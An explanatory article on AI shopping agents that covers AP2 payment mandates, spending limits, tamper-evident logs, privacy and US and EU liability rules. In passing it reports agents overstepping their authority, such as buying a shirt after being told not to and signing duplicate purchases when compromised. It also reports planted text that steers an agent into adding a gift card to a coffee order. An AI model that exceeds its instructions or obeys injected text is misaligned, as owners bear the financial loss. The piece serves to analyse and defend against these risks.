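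To limit grocery spending to $200 a month, the family would need a mandate with on-demand recurrence that expires at the end of the month, and someone would have to approve a new one for the next month. If the mandate instead set a $200 budget and a monthly frequency, the agent could buy groceries only once a month. The $200 would also have to last for the life of the mandate, because AP2's budget rule doesn't reset the total each month.

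Each open mandate works with only one agent key. If the phone, watch and speaker each have their own key, the family needs three mandates, and a $200 budget in each would allow $600 in total. A wallet could add up spending across the three mandates, but AP2 doesn't require this. The family could instead divide the $200 between the mandates or have all three devices send their orders to one agent. The current version of AP2 doesn't include a way for one agent to pass a mandate to another, though a later version may.

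AP2 relies heavily on the agent's side to prevent double spending. In the shoe example, a compromised agent could fill two baskets with the same $199 shoes and sign a closed mandate for each. Both purchases would meet the conditions on item, shop and price, but together they would cost $398.

The agent is supposed to wait for a receipt rejecting the first purchase before it signs a second. The credential provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Confusingly, the rule on double spending assigns the duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the AI model, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The guidance on agent keys suggests a more sensible design, in which ordinary code checks each mandate before signing it.

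That design works well if the agent's provider runs the signing code on its own servers, where the user can't change it. On a computer the user controls, an attacker who takes over the machine can remove the check and sign as many purchases as they like. The owner could also remove the check by accident by installing a modified version of the agent. Every signature would still be valid, so only a party outside the computer could notice that two purchases relied on one approval.

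A budget gives some protection because whoever checks it has to keep a total. But a one-off mandate, like the one for the shoes, doesn't need a budget. If a mandate allows payment through two wallets, each wallet may also count only the payments it receives.

Aviv's security analysis sets a stricter standard. An agent may reuse an open mandate only if the mandate's recurrence and budget conditions allow it and the purchases stay within every cumulative limit. Payment companies may well enforce this standard, but Aviv could find no complete public deployment of AP2 to test. FIDO could close the gap by requiring the credential provider to reject a second use of any mandate that doesn't explicitly allow one.

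### Pending charges and refunds

A running total also has to include money that the agent has promised but the shop hasn't yet collected. If it counts only settled payments, two orders could pass the check before either one appears in the total. *APEX* (2026), an experimental payment system for agents, calculates daily spending from payments that have settled or that the agent has already used to get a service. It sensibly excludes price requests, so an agent can compare ten shops without using up its budget. In *APEX*'s experiments, spending limits cut total spending by $150, or 27.3%.

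Cancelled orders are harder to handle. Suppose the family has spent $120 when the phone sends a $64 order and gets no reply. After ten minutes, the counter treats the order as failed and releases the $64. The speaker then places a $70 order. If the grocer did receive the first order, the family has now spent $254.

No waiting time is completely safe, because a lost order and a delayed confirmation look the same to the phone. Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep the money reserved until the receiving system either confirms the charge or guarantees that it has not accepted the request and never will. In plain words, their accounting rule is:

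available + moving between devices + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = budget

When the phone sends the order, the $64 moves from "reserved" to "uncertain". It can return to "available" only with proof that the order failed. If nobody can find out what happened, the family can count the $64 as spent for the month, which leaves less of the budget to use even though the family may not have lost any money.

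Zhu and Wang prove that spending stays within the budget despite crashes, repeated messages and late confirmations, but only if the agent has no other way to pay. The system must also be able to set a maximum charge in advance. For groceries, it could reserve $82 for a $79 order in case of substitutions and release any unused amount once the grocer charges the final total.

The family has to decide how refunds affect the budget. If it buys $64 of coffee in January and returns it in February, adding the refund to February's budget would let the agents spend $264 that month. The family could apply the refund to January instead, or ignore it and accept a slightly tighter budget. The counter should credit a refund only after the money arrives, since an agent could otherwise request a refund, spend the money again and never return the coffee.

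AP2 has no rule for subtracting a refund from a mandate's total. A refund on a public ledger is a new payment from the seller, so a smart-contract allowance wouldn't go back up unless its program was written to treat that payment as a refund.

### Cutting off a device that is offline

A parent who loses the watch can freeze its card, but an offline allowance is harder to cancel. If the watch holds $20 for offline spending, it can't receive the cancellation while it is disconnected, and a till that accepts offline payments may still take the money. The family should set the allowance at an amount it can afford to lose and make it expire quickly, perhaps every night.

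The family also shouldn't give the missing $20 to another device straight away, because a shop may have accepted an offline payment that it hasn't yet submitted. The $20 is safe to reuse only after the allowance has expired and the deadline for shops to submit payments made with it has passed, or after the watch reconnects and reports what it spent.

Zhu and Wang use version numbers to reject old permissions. When the parent cancels the watch's permission, the payment system starts requiring a higher number and refuses new requests that carry the old one. It can still complete a payment it accepted before the change, so the money for that payment has to stay reserved.

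On a public ledger, the parent can cancel an allowance by submitting a transaction, which takes effect once the blockchain processes it. If a thief's payment goes through first, the cancellation does not stop it.

AP2 relies mainly on expiry dates. Its documentation recommends that agents give users a way to manage active mandates, but it doesn't cover managing them from a separate wallet. Deleting a mandate through a compromised agent would achieve little, since the attacker may have kept a copy and the agent's key. The parent needs to ask the credential provider to refuse the mandate, but AP2 defines no standard message for that request.

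## What should be recorded, and who keeps the records?

A running total shows how much a family's agents have spent, but not whether anyone asked for the purchases. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be correct and still not settle a dispute, because nothing in them connects the charge to the task the customer gave the agent.

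The shop had no reason to refuse the purchase. The customer may have connected the agent to their shop account weeks earlier, and that permission still covered checkout. The agent's provider had the instruction "do not buy", but the shop couldn't check it.

Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, had encountered a similar problem in research on data breaches. When an organisation's identifiers changed or failed to match, its history was split into several incomplete records. When an agent buys something, the shop may recognise the provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may use a different identifier for the same customer.

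### Five requirements

Luitel lists five things that companies would need to have in place. In the shirt case, they would work like this:

1. The agent's provider signs a record that ties the customer's account to this agent, at this time, for this task.
2. The provider turns the request into limits that other companies can check: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and don't pass purchasing power to another agent. The customer approves these limits before the agent starts.
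3. A task reference, a random code used for this one job, travels with each request and appears in every company's records.
4. The shop checks the signed limits before accepting the order. Because they prohibit buying, it refuses.
5. Each company keeps its records in a form that reveals later changes.

Only the shop's check would have stopped the purchase. The rest would help someone work out afterwards what happened.

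The provider could make a mistake when it turns the customer's words into limits, so Luitel would have it keep the original request too. That would help with the misread coffee order, where the customer asked for "two of the usual coffee" and the limits might allow two one-kilogram bags.

AP2 meets some of these requirements. But a mandate states what an agent may buy, so a customer who doesn't want the agent to buy anything has no mandate to sign. A shop that required mandates would refuse the shirt order, but one that also accepts ordinary checkouts would let it through. The missing mandate would then prove little, since most legitimate orders don't have one either.

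Luitel's design also relies on a provider to sign the first record. Someone who runs OpenClaw would need the wallet on their phone to sign it instead.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A tamper-evident record lets people detect a later change or deletion. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry gets a short code calculated from the entry itself and the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

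Here eᵢ is an entry, hᵢ is its code, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀.

Real hash functions are too complicated to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the idea. Multiply the previous code by 7, add the price in dollars, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Starting from 1, three orders produce these codes:

| Entry | Order | Calculation | Code |
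|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee, $16 | 7 × 1 + 16 = 23 | 23 |
| 2 | Coffee, $64 | 7 × 23 + 64 = 225, remainder 31 | 31 |
| 3 | Nappies, $38 | 7 × 31 + 38 = 255, remainder 61 | 61 |

Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation and compare the results with the stored codes. If somebody changes the second order to $16, its code becomes 80 and the next code becomes 16, and neither matches. Removing the second order changes the final code to 5, and swapping the last two orders changes it to 2.

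The toy version is easy to cheat because a $161 order would produce the same code as the $64 one. A real hash function such as SHA-256 computes the code from every character of the entry, and finding another entry with the same code is practically impossible.

But a hash chain doesn't protect the end of the log. If someone deletes the entry for the nappies, the log ends at 31, as it would if the family had never ordered them. Someone who controls the whole log can also change an old entry and recalculate every code after it. Signatures prevent outsiders from doing this, but not whoever holds the signing key.

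Giving the latest code, or fingerprint, to someone else solves this. A witness who received 61 after the third order would notice if the log later ended in 31 or 16. The witness doesn't need to see the orders, and one fingerprint covers every entry before it.

Entries added since the last fingerprint are unprotected, so if the agent's software sent a fingerprint only once a night, a day's purchases could be deleted. The software could instead send a fingerprint before each payment and wait for the witness to confirm it.

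Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a hash-chained log that their company, Aurite AI, is testing with a few customers. Signing each entry before the agent acts makes requests queue, while signing later leaves a period when the log isn't yet tamper-evident. A family that places a dozen orders a month would hardly notice the delay from signing first, but the choice would be harder for a business with thousands of agents.

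A hash chain also can't reveal a purchase that nobody recorded. If an agent pays with a saved card and skips the log, every code will still match. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore want an exported log to state the period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software can't tell, it should report the log as incomplete, but their own software at first failed to do this. One of their components for verifying records also checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A family can check for missing purchases more simply by comparing the log with its card statements.

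### When the record keeper is in the dispute

Suppose the family complains about the coffee and produces a log from its home computer that gives the instruction as "two 250-gram bags of coffee". The grocer can't tell whether the family wrote that before the order or after the complaint. Even an intact hash chain wouldn't help, because the family could have rebuilt the chain after changing the log.

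A log kept only by the agent's provider has the same flaw. In the shirt case, the main evidence against the provider is its own record of the instruction. If that record contained only a request to find a shirt, the customer would struggle to prove that the instruction had included anything more. Oswal and Cadeddu consider ordinary logs adequate for fixing software but not for settling disputes, because the party whose conduct is in question writes, stores and displays them.

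They propose letting customers export the records and verify them with a separate tool. They acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could still rewrite the log, and that only someone with an earlier export could show that it had changed. The customer therefore needs a copy before a dispute starts. Few families will export logs every week, but a provider could automatically send a signed copy of each instruction to the owner's phone.

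A second signature makes a record more reliable only if a different party controls it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) presents AgentBound, a framework in which the agent and a separate enforcement service both sign a receipt for each action. But a company that runs both, or an owner who runs both at home, can produce both signatures. Signatures from the shop and the owner's wallet would be better evidence, because neither side could change the record alone.

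Records kept by only one side still help show what went wrong. They can also be convincing when they count against whoever kept them. If the provider's own log contains "do not buy", the provider can hardly claim the customer made it up.

### Where to keep the copies

| Keeper | What its records can show | What they usually lack | Weakness in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device | The instruction, the limits and the approval | What the shop did after the order | The owner, or an attacker who controls the device, may be able to change them |
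| The shop | The basket, price, address and delivery | The instruction | The shop wants to keep the sale |
| The payment provider | The amount, payee and time | The items and the instruction | The provider may have to bear the loss |
| An independent witness | That a record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since | The contents of the record | The witness can't tell whether the record was true |

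Each party should keep the records it already needs, marked with a shared task reference, while a witness keeps only fingerprints of them. Giving one company all of these records would make disputes easier to investigate, but that company would know everything the family buys and why.

The right witness depends on the dispute. Google could witness purchases by OpenClaw, but not by Gemini, its own agent. The family's bank would be suitable if the family were arguing with the grocer, but not if it wanted the bank to refund the money. A public log would remove the need to pick one company. Web browsers already rely on public logs to expose improperly issued website certificates.

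Android's Intrusion Logging is a working example of a record that its owner can't erase, though Google designed it for investigating spyware. *Android 17 makes it harder for spyware to cover its tracks* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that it stores encrypted records of security and network events, including app activity, on Google's servers, and that Google says it can't read them. Neither Google nor the user can delete the records for 12 months, even if the user closes the account, so someone who takes over the phone can't remove earlier evidence.

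Users have to turn Intrusion Logging on, and it isn't designed to record baskets or instructions. But it shows that a phone maker can keep evidence for its users without being able to read it.

### A record of one purchase

Kaul and colleagues include the exact version of every rule in a receipt, so that an outsider can rerun the decision. Rerunning works for a fixed rule such as an $80 limit, but it wouldn't explain why the model chose the wrong coffee, because the same model might choose differently next time.

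A household needs a smaller record. This one is for the misread coffee order, assuming that a parent approved it on their phone:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reference | A random code | Which records belong together | Everyone involved |
| Instruction | "Two of the usual coffee", by kitchen speaker | What the person asked for | The device |
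| Limits | One grocer, up to $80, today only | What the agent was allowed to do | The device and wallet; the shop, in part |
| Agent | The versions of OpenClaw and its model | Whether an update changed its behaviour | The device |
| Basket | 2 × 1 kg coffee, $64, home address | What the shop agreed to sell | The device and shop |
| Approval | Parent's phone, 6:04 p.m., with the text on the screen | Who approved the order and what they saw | The device and wallet |
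| Check | Grocer allowed, $64 within limit, passed | Whether the controls worked | Whoever made the check |
| Payment | Payment number, amount and result | Whether money moved | The device, wallet, shop and issuer |
| Outcome | Order number, delivery and any refund | How the purchase ended | The device and shop |
| Chain code and signature | The code for this entry | Whether anyone changed the log | The device; the witness gets only the code |

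The instruction and basket suggest that the agent misread the request. The approval record shows whether the parent could have caught the mistake, which would have been easier to spot on a screen showing "2 × 1 kg coffee" than on one showing only "Coffee, $64". Delivery and refunds happen later, so the software should add them as new entries instead of changing the old one.

The record leaves out the card number, the screenshots and the rest of the conversation. These would rarely help settle a dispute about coffee, and a thief could misuse them.

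The log should also include failed attempts. Luitel suggests sending the customer a plain-language receipt showing that the agent searched three shops and tried to buy a shirt, but the shop blocked the purchase. Without the receipt, the customer might never learn that the agent had ignored an instruction.

If a log records every refusal separately, a stuck agent that retries every minute would add 480 identical entries in eight hours. For actions that nobody has defined yet, Oswal and Cadeddu keep one row for each type of action instead of one for each attempt. They also record only the names of the fields, such as "recipient", not their contents, because nobody has decided which values are safe to store. A household log could similarly record the first refusal in full and then count the repeats.

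### What phones and payment systems record now

Google promised a 24-hour history of assistant activity for Android's Privacy Dashboard, but the feature had no release date in May, according to Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone*. It still wasn't out on August 31, according to Mehta's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026).

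Google released the finished version of that Android update on November 10. *Android 17 QPR2 is here, and it's more than just a Pixel makeover* (Bonggolto, 2026) introduces the update with interface changes and features for folding phones, so it is unclear whether the update includes the assistant history.

As Google describes it, the history would show that Gemini had used the grocery app but not what it ordered. It would also expire before many parcels arrive. Android Authority's *Privacy Dashboard's new 7-day view is not going to wait for Android 16* (2024) reported that Google had extended the dashboard's log of app permissions from 24 hours to seven days, so Google could keep this history for longer too.

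Another log in the August beta covers data leaving Private Compute Core, an isolated part of Android that handles sensitive information. Siddiqui (2026), in *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside your phone's secure sandbox*, reports that users can keep limited records for up to three days or detailed ones for up to 12 hours. Users can download or delete these records. Letting users delete them is good for privacy, but it makes the log weaker evidence than Intrusion Logging.

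Google's servers may hold the instruction itself. If the Gemini Apps Activity setting is on, Google saves prompts and replies to the user's account, according to 9to5Google. If it is off, Google still saves conversations for up to 72 hours. Someone who turns it off for privacy might therefore have no copy of the "do not buy" instruction by the time the shirt arrives.

AP2 does more to connect the companies' records. The shop's receipt contains the result, the hash of the mandate, the time and, if the order succeeded, an order number. The payment receipt has a payment number and may include confirmation numbers from the processor and card network.

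If someone disputed the $199 shoe purchase, an investigator would recalculate the hash of the shop's signed basket, check that it matched the hash in both mandates, and then check that each receipt referred to the right mandate. If everything matched, the records would show what the owner had allowed, what the shop had offered and what the agent had paid.

But the investigator has to obtain these records first. AP2 lists parties that may be able to provide them and leaves the rules on retention and retrieval to others. The card issuer might obtain the payment mandate but have no access to the basket. The documentation suggests using the hash in the payment mandate to look up the matching checkout mandate automatically from the shop or the agent, but the current version doesn't define this lookup.

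Companies also have to keep the original encoded text. If a shop rebuilt the basket from its database and wrote the price as 199.0 instead of 19900, the hash would no longer match, even though the price was the same.

The agent is the only party on AP2's list that may be able to supply both halves of the evidence. If the owner runs OpenClaw, both halves might be stored on one home computer, where a failed disk or an attacker could destroy them. The wallet on the owner's phone would be a sensible place for a second copy.

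A complete set of AP2 records would still omit the start of the shirt dispute. Nobody can calculate the hash that links the mandates until the shop has signed a basket, and the mandates have no field for the owner's original words. Luitel's task reference begins with the owner's instruction, so it would cover a search that was never meant to end in a purchase.

### What the records reveal

A family's shopping instructions can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a drinking problem. If the weekly vegetable order stops for two weeks, someone who sees the log may guess that the house is empty. A gift order contains a friend's name and address, and a kitchen speaker may record a guest's request, though neither person agreed to be in the family's records.

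The log also affects privacy within the family. A parent who can read every entry will see a teenager's purchases, and a controlling partner could use the log to monitor the other partner. Instead, the person who manages the budget could see only the amounts, while each person could read their own instructions and shopping baskets.

AP2 limits what companies learn through selective disclosure, which lets an owner reveal part of a signed record without revealing the rest. Suppose a mandate allows purchases from three shops:

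1. The wallet combines each shop's details with a different random value, called a salt, and calculates a hash of the two.
2. The wallet signs the mandate with the three hashes in place of the shops' details.
3. The agent sends the grocer the signed mandate, along with the grocer's own details and their salt.
4. The grocer calculates the hash and checks that it is in the mandate. The other two shops remain hidden.

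Without a salt, the grocer could hash the details of every likely competitor and look for a match. AP2 also lets the wallet add decoy hashes, so the grocer can't tell how many shops the family approved.

If a dispute arises, the owner can reveal more, provided someone has kept the hidden details and their salts. But the owner might reveal only the details that help their case, and an investigator couldn't tell a hidden detail from a decoy. The investigator should therefore ask for specific fields, such as the spending limit, and take any refusal into account.

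Task references create another privacy risk: if they are permanent, companies could use them to follow a family from shop to shop. Luitel recommends a short-lived code that contains no personal details and that only the companies involved in the task can see. An agent that signed every order with the same key would undo this protection, because companies could compare the keys instead. A new key for each task would fix that, but a shop could then no longer recognise a returning agent by its key.

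Even a witness that sees only fingerprints could learn when the family shops. The agent's software could hide this by also sending fingerprints at regular times, whether or not anyone has bought anything.

Some parts of the record need to be kept longer than others. The software could delete screenshots once the order is complete. The family should keep the instruction, limits and basket at least until the deadlines for returns and disputes have passed, or longer if the law requires it. Keeping them for only 24 or 72 hours is too short because, for example, a free trial may start charging after a month.

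Deleting an entry would normally break the hash chain. To avoid this, the software can first hash each entry with a salt, sᵢ, and build the chain from the results:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(sᵢ ‖ eᵢ))

The family can then delete the entry and its salt but keep the inner hash. The chain still works, and nobody can use the hash to check whether the deleted entry was for a pregnancy test. An investigator could see that an entry had existed, but not what it contained, so the software should suspend automatic deletion as soon as someone reports a wrong purchase. Deleting the family's copy doesn't delete the grocer's or the bank's, so each of those copies needs its own time limit.

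## Who bears the loss when the agent buys the wrong thing?

Good records can show how a purchase went wrong, but who pays for it depends mostly on what the owner had authorised.

If a thief picks up an unlocked phone and has the agent order $78 of spirits, nobody with authority approved the payment, and the bank normally has to refund most or all of it. An agent that buys a shirt after its owner told it only to look for one has exceeded its authority, but in the US the owner could well have to pay.

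Wagman imagines an agent booking a $5,000 family holiday. The family authorised every payment, but the agent booked the wrong weekend, a hotel far from the beach and a fare without checked bags. Wagman points out that existing dispute procedures may offer some remedy but don't settle who should bear a loss that comes from the agent's judgement.

### Payments nobody authorised

Two federal regulations protect US customers. Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts, while Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both, with official comments on how to apply them.

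Under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, customers can lose up to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning about a theft, and up to $500 if they take longer. If they leave an unauthorised transfer on a statement unreported for more than 60 days, they can lose everything a thief takes after that.

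Suppose a parent discovers on Monday that someone has stolen their phone, which can pay from a debit card. The thief orders $78 of spirits on Tuesday and $300 of electronics on Thursday. If the parent calls the bank by midnight on Wednesday, they lose at most $50. If they wait until Friday, they can lose $350: $50 from Tuesday and the whole $300 from Thursday. With a credit card, they could lose at most $50 in either case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* adds that the card networks' own "zero liability" rules often reduce the customer's share to nothing.

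The bank can often pass the loss to the shop by reversing the payment through a chargeback, unless the shop can show that the cardholder authorised the order. A grocer that accepted an agent's order without a mandate may struggle to show this.

Several US banks have recently told customers that the risk of using agents is theirs. The Korean article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi's new terms treat everything an outside agent does in an account as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. Wells Fargo updated its terms too, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

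These terms may protect the bank less than they appear to. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* explains that no agreement can make a customer pay more for an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. Carelessness doesn't raise the limit, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. If a criminal steals a bank password from an agent's memory and empties the account, Citi's terms probably can't leave the customer with the whole loss.

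Bank terms that put an AI agent's losses on customers have more force when the agent itself makes the payment, because that payment may not count as unauthorised. California is examining whether such terms are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

### Payments outside the agent's authority

Regulation E protects customers much less when they have given someone else access. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, if a customer lets a relative or colleague make payments and that person exceeds their authority, the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. If a parent lends a teenager a debit card for $20 of petrol and the teenager spends $90 on trainers, the parent can't recover the money under this regulation.

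An agent that buys a shirt against instructions resembles the teenager. But the rule refers to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. The table shows several ways courts could deal with this, applied to the $66 debit card order in which planted text added a $50 gift card to $16 of coffee.

| How a court might view the agent | Who started the payment | Who bears the $50 |
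|---|---|---|
| As the owner's tool | The owner | The owner, because the payment was authorised |
| As part of the company that provides it | The company, using access the owner gave it | The owner, until they tell the bank to stop |
| As a tool the attacker took over | The attacker, without authority | The bank or shop, apart from any share the owner owes |

No company provides a self-run agent in this sense, so an OpenClaw owner's dispute would probably depend on whether the court saw the agent as the owner's tool or the attacker's. The same payment included coffee the family wanted, which complicates the argument that the agent was the attacker's tool.

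The view that an agent is its owner's tool has some recent support. When the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order against Perplexity, it reasoned that the customer accesses Amazon and the assistant only helps. That ruling was about hacking laws, but a bank could use the same reasoning to argue that the customer also makes every purchase. Customers could then have to pay for their agents' mistakes because of the same reasoning that lets them use those agents in shops.

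Credit cards have a different test. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* treats a payment as unauthorised only if whoever used the card lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the owner's own conduct gives the shop good reason to believe the agent is allowed to buy. Connecting an agent to a shop account with a saved card might be enough, so the shirt's owner might do no better with a credit card.

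The owner of the gift card order would probably bear the loss. Regulation E's comment on fraud covers a person who tricks the customer into handing over the means of payment. Regulation Z's comment also covers someone who starts a transaction through fraud in some other way, which is closer to how planted text works.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts have yet to apply the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to lead to litigation. In the meantime, an owner whose agent exceeds its instructions should switch it off and also tell the bank. If a court treats the agent like the teenager, the owner remains liable for later payments until the bank is notified.

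### Is the owner bound by the order?

Even if the bank refunds a payment, the shop can still argue that the customer owes it the money. Whether the customer does depends on contract law. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 law that deals with purchases made by software.

UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knows about it. Under UETA's official commentary, the program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The family that asked for "two of the usual coffee" has therefore probably bought two one-kilogram bags. But the commentary also anticipated software acting autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

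UETA also lets people undo some errors. A person who types 100 instead of 10 on an automated checkout can cancel the order if the checkout gave them no chance to correct the mistake. They must notify the shop promptly and return the goods as instructed, and they must not have benefited from them.

This rule is unlikely to help with the coffee. It may not apply at all, because the family's agent made the mistake, not a person. If a court treated the agent's error as the family's, it would ask whether the checkout offered a chance to correct it. Most checkouts show the basket before payment, and if the agent clicks past that page, the family has probably had its chance.

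Another UETA rule may be more useful. If both sides agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that side can undo an error the procedure would have caught. Suppose the family and the grocer have agreed to use AP2 mandates, and the mandate allows only 250-gram bags. If the grocer skips the item check and ships one-kilogram bags, the family would have a good argument for cancelling. It would not have that argument if the agent had written the larger bags into the mandate and a parent had approved it.

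Where UETA does not settle the matter, the general law of mistake applies. A court may release a buyer from a mistaken order if the seller knew or had reason to know of the mistake. This would be easier to show for an order of 200 kilograms of coffee than for an order of two kilograms, because the larger order gives the seller more reason to suspect a mistake.

Establishing who knew of a mistake is harder when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2*, two programs traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the trading platform reversed the deals. Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that the platform had no right to do so. To decide whether the side that gained knew of the mistake, the court looked at what its programmer knew. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose developers did not have any particular grocery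 order in mind when they built it.

### The holiday, item by item

The family can recover some of its $5,000 under rules that have nothing to do with agents. US airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours or let customers who book directly cancel within 24 hours without a penalty, as long as the flight is at least a week away. A parent who reads the confirmation that evening can cancel the wrong flights even though the fare is nonrefundable, but probably can't if they first notice the mistake a week later.

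The family bears the loss on the hotel unless the listing misdescribed its location. The airline might bear the loss for the missing bags, because its own agent made the offer that removed them. If the offer hid that change, the family could complain that the airline had misled them. Blaming the software would be a poor defence. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its chatbot gave a passenger about fares.

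The choice of card also affects who bears the loss. Regulation Z lets credit card customers dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. It also lets them hold the card issuer responsible for some complaints against the shop, normally for purchases over $50 made in their home state or within 100 miles of home. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards, so those customers depend on the card network's rules and the shop's goodwill. But even a credit card customer has little to dispute if a hotel provided the room that the agent booked.

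For ordinary shopping, returning the goods is usually the best remedy. If the grocer accepts returns, a family can take back two unopened bags of coffee ordered by mistake without proving who was at fault.

### European payment rules

In the EU, a customer must personally approve most electronic payments with two kinds of proof, such as their phone and a fingerprint. This is called strong customer authentication. For online payments, each approval covers only one amount and one payee, so an agent can't use approval for a €16 order to pay for a €66 one.

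Banks can skip this step for online payments of up to €30. They have to ask for approval again once the customer has made five such payments or spent €100, depending on which measure the bank uses. Under the €100 measure, a faulty agent could place about a dozen €9 milk orders before anyone had to approve one.

The second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, requires banks to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless they have grounds to suspect fraud by the customer and report those grounds. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, and nothing if the bank didn't require strong authentication. The bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised, and a record that someone used the customer's credentials isn't necessarily enough.

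European customers, unlike Americans, can lose the whole amount if they were grossly negligent with their passwords or cards and the bank required strong authentication. A bank could argue that giving a banking password to OpenClaw is gross negligence, especially if the bank's terms forbid it. The customer could reply that millions of people use agents, and that the bank should have offered a safer way to connect one. A court would have to decide, and it might rule differently if the agent had a restricted virtual card.

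The directive is less help when the agent misreads an instruction. If a parent approves a €64 coffee order with a fingerprint, the payment is authorised, even if they had asked for something else. There is an exception for payments that the shop triggers later, if the customer hadn't agreed to an exact amount. The customer can then claim a refund within eight weeks if the sum is more than they could reasonably have expected. This might help with a standing grocery order that triples in price, but not with the wrong vegetables at the usual price.

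EU negotiators agreed on a replacement, the Payment Services Regulation, in November 2025, but it does not apply yet. It will require banks to refund customers who are deceived by a criminal posing as their bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police. If a fraudster starts or changes a payment, the regulation will also treat that payment as unauthorised. That could cover cases where planted text changes an agent's order, though the negotiators were mainly concerned with fraud against people.

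European shoppers already have a simpler protection, the right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This would cover the unopened coffee but not the vegetables or the family holiday, because the right excludes fresh food and most travel bookings for fixed dates.

### When a maker or developer is liable

Customers might also claim against whoever made the faulty software. This is difficult in the US because courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses from a defective product unless a contract or a consumer protection law provides for them. Contracts seldom do, and Google's terms, for example, make the user responsible for what Gemini buys.

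A company's terms of service don't excuse everything, as the FTC's cases over children's in-app purchases showed. A device maker would be in a weak position if its approval screen showed $16 while the phone signed a payment of $66. So would an app developer whose function placed two orders for one request. In both examples, one company controlled the part that failed, and a test could reproduce the fault.

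Recovering the loss from the model's publisher is harder. If OpenClaw buys the wrong product when asked for "the usual coffee", the cause could be the model, the harness, the owner's instructions or an outdated shopping list. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model may also have no contract with its publisher beyond a licence that disclaims all responsibility.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive compensates people only for certain kinds of harm, and losing money on a bad purchase isn't one of them. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. For the harms it covers, people don't have to prove that the maker of a defective product was careless, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

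| What a defective agent does | Harm | Can the owner claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the wrong size of coffee | Money | No |
| Books a holiday for the wrong weekend | Money | No |
| Orders food with peanuts for a child it has been told is allergic | Injury | Yes, if the defect caused the injury |
| Deletes the family's photos while tidying up receipts | Lost personal data | Yes, if the defect caused the loss |

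The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in the software. A family that downloads OpenClaw might therefore have nobody to claim from after an injury, while a family that buys a home computer with OpenClaw already installed could claim from the computer's manufacturer.

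Supplying free software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Open-weight models are a difficult case because a company may give away the files but earn money from a hosted version of the same model. Courts have yet to decide whether the free copy is then exempt.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, which in some countries can cover financial losses, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Contracts and payment rules therefore still mostly determine who bears the loss from a wrong purchase.

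### Proposals for sharing the loss

Uncertainty about liability already affects what agents may do. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America will keep its restrictions on agents while it works out who is ultimately liable for the payments they authorise.

A panel discussed the same question in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), the panellists considered how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to an agent. They also discussed the different dispute rights for credit and debit cards, and the danger that an agent given one shopping task gets more access to a bank account than the purchase needs.

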